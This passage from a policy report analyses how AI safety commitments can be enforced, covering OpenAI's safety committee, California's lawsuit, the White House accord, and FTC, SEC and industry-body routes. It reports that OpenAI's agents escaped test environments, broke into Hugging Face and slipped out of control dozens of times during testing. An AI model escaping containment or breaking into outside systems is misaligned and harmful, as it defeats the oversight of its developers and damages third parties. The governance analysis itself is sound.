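If OpenAI released a model that the committee had forbidden, Bonta could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose authority both sides have accepted. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fine, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. OpenAI's lawyers might reply that the memorandum calls these promises "Representations", on which Bonta relied when he decided not to object, and that breaking one only allows him to reopen that decision. But the memorandum introduces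 the list of promises with the words "It is therefore agreed", which supports Bonta's side.

A committee that never used its powers would be a harder problem. Bonta could not easily ask a judge to make its members more cautious. He could claim that they had neglected their duty to the Foundation's mission, but he would need evidence of what they knew, and OpenAI would hold most of it.

### Has the committee used its powers?

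The best evidence comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

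His testimony suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that managers take its requests seriously. It also partly answers a critic named Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" when the restructuring was announced because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter's quoted words do not show which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may predate the memorandum, because the committee already had its authority in September 2024. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

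The committee's role in the events of July 2026 is also unclear. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of the break-in, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. The campaigners also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members work part-time.

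The Foundation has a remedy for the lack of staff. The company must provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain calls this a worrying departure from the 2025 agreements. Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have had the committee in mind, but his description of the Foundation leaves out any role in supervising a laboratory.

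OpenAI has kept some promises that are easy to check. It agreed to add, within a year, a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since two of eleven directors now sit only on that board.

Campaigners differ on how good the deal was. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found important questions unanswered, and OpenAI did not respond when the outlet asked how the company would preserve the Foundation's independence. The Economic Security Project quotes a member of another coalition who wants Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI goes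 public.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta began a formal investigation after the Hugging Face break-in and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. Delaware has also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Fifteen states have separately demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

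Bonta sued on 16 November for unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. He did not rely on the memorandum. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI assured people it tested models under strict control while it knowingly used a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

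OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

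The general laws help Bonta because they cover tests as well as releases and do not require him to prove what the committee knew. They also allow penalties, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to every user. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

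Changes to how OpenAI works could matter more than the money. A court order or settlement could require OpenAI to get its safety committee's consent for tests with reduced safeguards, or to give the committee's members their own staff. A settlement of this kind created Facebook's privacy committee. Nobody has yet announced such terms for OpenAI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Reporters have not named the people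 who wrote it.

The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
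3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor as a fourth layer. The auditor would give directors a source of information other than the chief executive, which Boeing's board lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. The accord also covers training, so the committee should hear about dangerous tests as well as launches.

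But the accord does not give the committee the power to halt a model. Its members are supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, which may be difficult if the chief executive wants to launch before fixing them. OpenAI's committee has much stronger powers under the 2025 agreements. The accord also does not define "independent", so a committee that a controlling founder can replace might qualify. A company can satisfy all four layers without having a management-level safety council.

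The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "statement of principles". In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presents it as proof that the companies are "accepting responsibility". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

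### The milestones of 3 December

Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set the accord's first dates, which CNA lists from a White House statement.

| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models' unexpected access to outside systems | The companies "agreed" |
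| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | The companies "will aim" |

The softest wording applies to the only layer of oversight above the chief executive. If a company's committee has not met by 31 January, the company could say that it had aimed to hold the meeting, which would be hard to disprove.

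The timetable is also tight. The companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor. In the autumn, OpenAI had about as long to finish its contracts with outside assessors and had not done so. An auditor hired at the end of December could hardly examine a company's controls by the end of January, so directors at the first committee meetings would have to rely mainly on what managers told them. The meetings could still be useful if directors agreed on what the auditor should examine and insisted on getting the report directly.

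### When a broken promise is deception

The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that advertises its compliance may become liable if the claim is false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and concerned something important to their choices.

Suppose Larkfield tells hospitals that its safety council approves every model before release, then releases one that the council has never seen. Larkfield's statement was a specific factual claim, and a hospital might well have chosen the company because of it. A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge. A promise that the company intended to keep but later abandoned falls somewhere in between, especially if the company announced the change.

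The FTC's powers work slowly. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out a method the agency had long used to recover customers' money. The FTC normally seeks an order that lasts for years, and if the company breaks it, the agency can ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, which led to the 2019 settlement that created its privacy committee.

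Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. Yet on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry is not an accusation and may end without a case.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. California's suit against OpenAI is an early test of whether an AI company's safety promises can count as deceptive. If Bonta wins on that claim, companies will have to check their published safety policies as carefully as their advertisements, and they may decide to promise less.

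### What investors can do about it

Under the main anti-fraud rule in securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue a company that misleads investors about something important. Investors who lost money as a result can also sue, but they must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule also applies to private share sales, so it covers OpenAI even before a stock market listing.

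The law is stricter about public offerings. If Anthropic's offering documents contained an important false statement, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Its directors could be liable too, unless they had reasonably investigated the statement. A claim that the board's safety committee reviews every launch would need to be true on the day of the offering. A warning that the company might put revenue ahead of safety would be hard to challenge in court, because the company would have disclosed the risk.

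The Boeing case shows that securities law can apply to a company's statements about safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it had already identified a safety problem with the flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors. Neither of them admitted or denied the findings.

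The SEC's case against SolarWinds involved a document more like an AI safety framework. The company had posted a statement on its website, mainly for customers, describing its security practices. The SEC alleged that the practices were much worse than the statement claimed. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about the statement to proceed, because investors could read it too. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no trial settled whether the statement was fraudulent.

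A safety framework resembles that statement, since a company publishes it for everyone and investors may rely on it. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and they might have no loss to recover if a company secretly skipped its safety council and the launch made money. They would usually have a case only after an accident or a leak had lowered the share price.

### A FINRA for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an industry standards body. The signatories of the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. OpenAI argued for shared standards in an essay published on 30 November 2026, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. The company wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. It says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors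 follow comparable rules, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The obvious model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, and people with industry experience write many of its rules. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine them or bar individuals from the business. An AI equivalent could require every member to have a safety council with access to all test results, and could discipline an executive who released a model without a required vote.

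FINRA can do this because it has the government's backing. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body with so much power over its competitors' livelihoods needs a public supervisor. A body run by three AI companies would have none unless Congress provided one.

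Meta has objected to the plan, which matters because a voluntary body cannot impose rules on a company that refuses to join, and cautious members may lose business to that company. Members can also leave when a rule becomes expensive. Companies outside the founding group have reason to ask who writes the rules, since three market leaders could choose tests that suit their own models or impose costs that smaller rivals cannot bear. Agreements among competitors to delay products may also break antitrust law. Public supervision and a majority of members from outside the industry would reduce these risks.

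### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. Trump and the companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they set an end-of-2026 deadline for hiring auditors. The outside audits that Illinois requires will not start until 2028. A voluntary agreement can also cover companies in every state.

The other main argument for voluntary commitments is expertise. The people who know how an agent escapes from a test environment mostly work for AI companies, and they can revise a standard in weeks when a new danger appears, whereas a legislature might write today's testing methods into a statute and leave them there for years. Voluntary practice can also show which rules work before anyone makes them compulsory.

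The record of such commitments is mixed at best. Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made an earlier set of voluntary promises to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored what the companies had disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 53%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security, but outsiders can take little reassurance from promises they cannot check.

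Voluntary commitments have a longer record in the chemical industry. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles, but in its early years they faced neither outside audits nor clear penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found no evidence that the programme had sped up their environmental improvement. Members seemed to improve more slowly. Because companies chose whether to join, other differences between them may explain part of the result, but it is consistent with the concern that weak performers join for the reputation.

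The accord improves on early Responsible Care in one respect by calling for outside auditors, but it still relies on each company to choose its auditor and act on the findings. Legislators might also treat the accord as a reason to wait. Basu says it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to AI safety failures, and Trump has opposed state rules that would go further.

### Who can compel a company to comply

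The instruments differ most in who can act when a company breaks its word.

| Instrument | Who can compel compliance | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | The attorney general; the safety committee within OpenAI | Court action; an order to halt a release | Covers one company; no fixed penalty |
| Delaware's conditions for OpenAI | The attorney general; the same committee | Powers over charities; an order to halt a release | Covers one company; depends on what the state learns |
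| White House accord | Nobody | Public and political pressure | No penalties or halt power |
| Consumer protection law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Court orders and, in some cases, penalties | Usually needs a misleading claim or unfair conduct |
| Securities law | The SEC and investors | Penalties and damages | Protects investors, usually after a loss |
| Planned standards body | Its members, if they give it powers | Its own rules; perhaps expulsion | Cannot bind outsiders such as Meta |

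By this measure, the agreements with OpenAI are the strongest commitments here, because they combine a named committee, a defined power and public officials who can go to court. The accord covers more companies but is the weakest. A signatory could easily strengthen it by adopting a charter that gives its new committee the power to halt a release.

The attorneys general could not easily get the same terms elsewhere. They had leverage over OpenAI because a charity controlled it and wanted to restructure. Anthropic, Meta and xAI have no charity in that position, so a state would need a lawsuit, a settlement or the power to approve something else the company wants. The next opportunity to influence OpenAI may be its stock market listing. Altman has said the company will delay the listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". Before any change that materially weakened the Foundation's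 control, Bonta would have 21 days to examine it.
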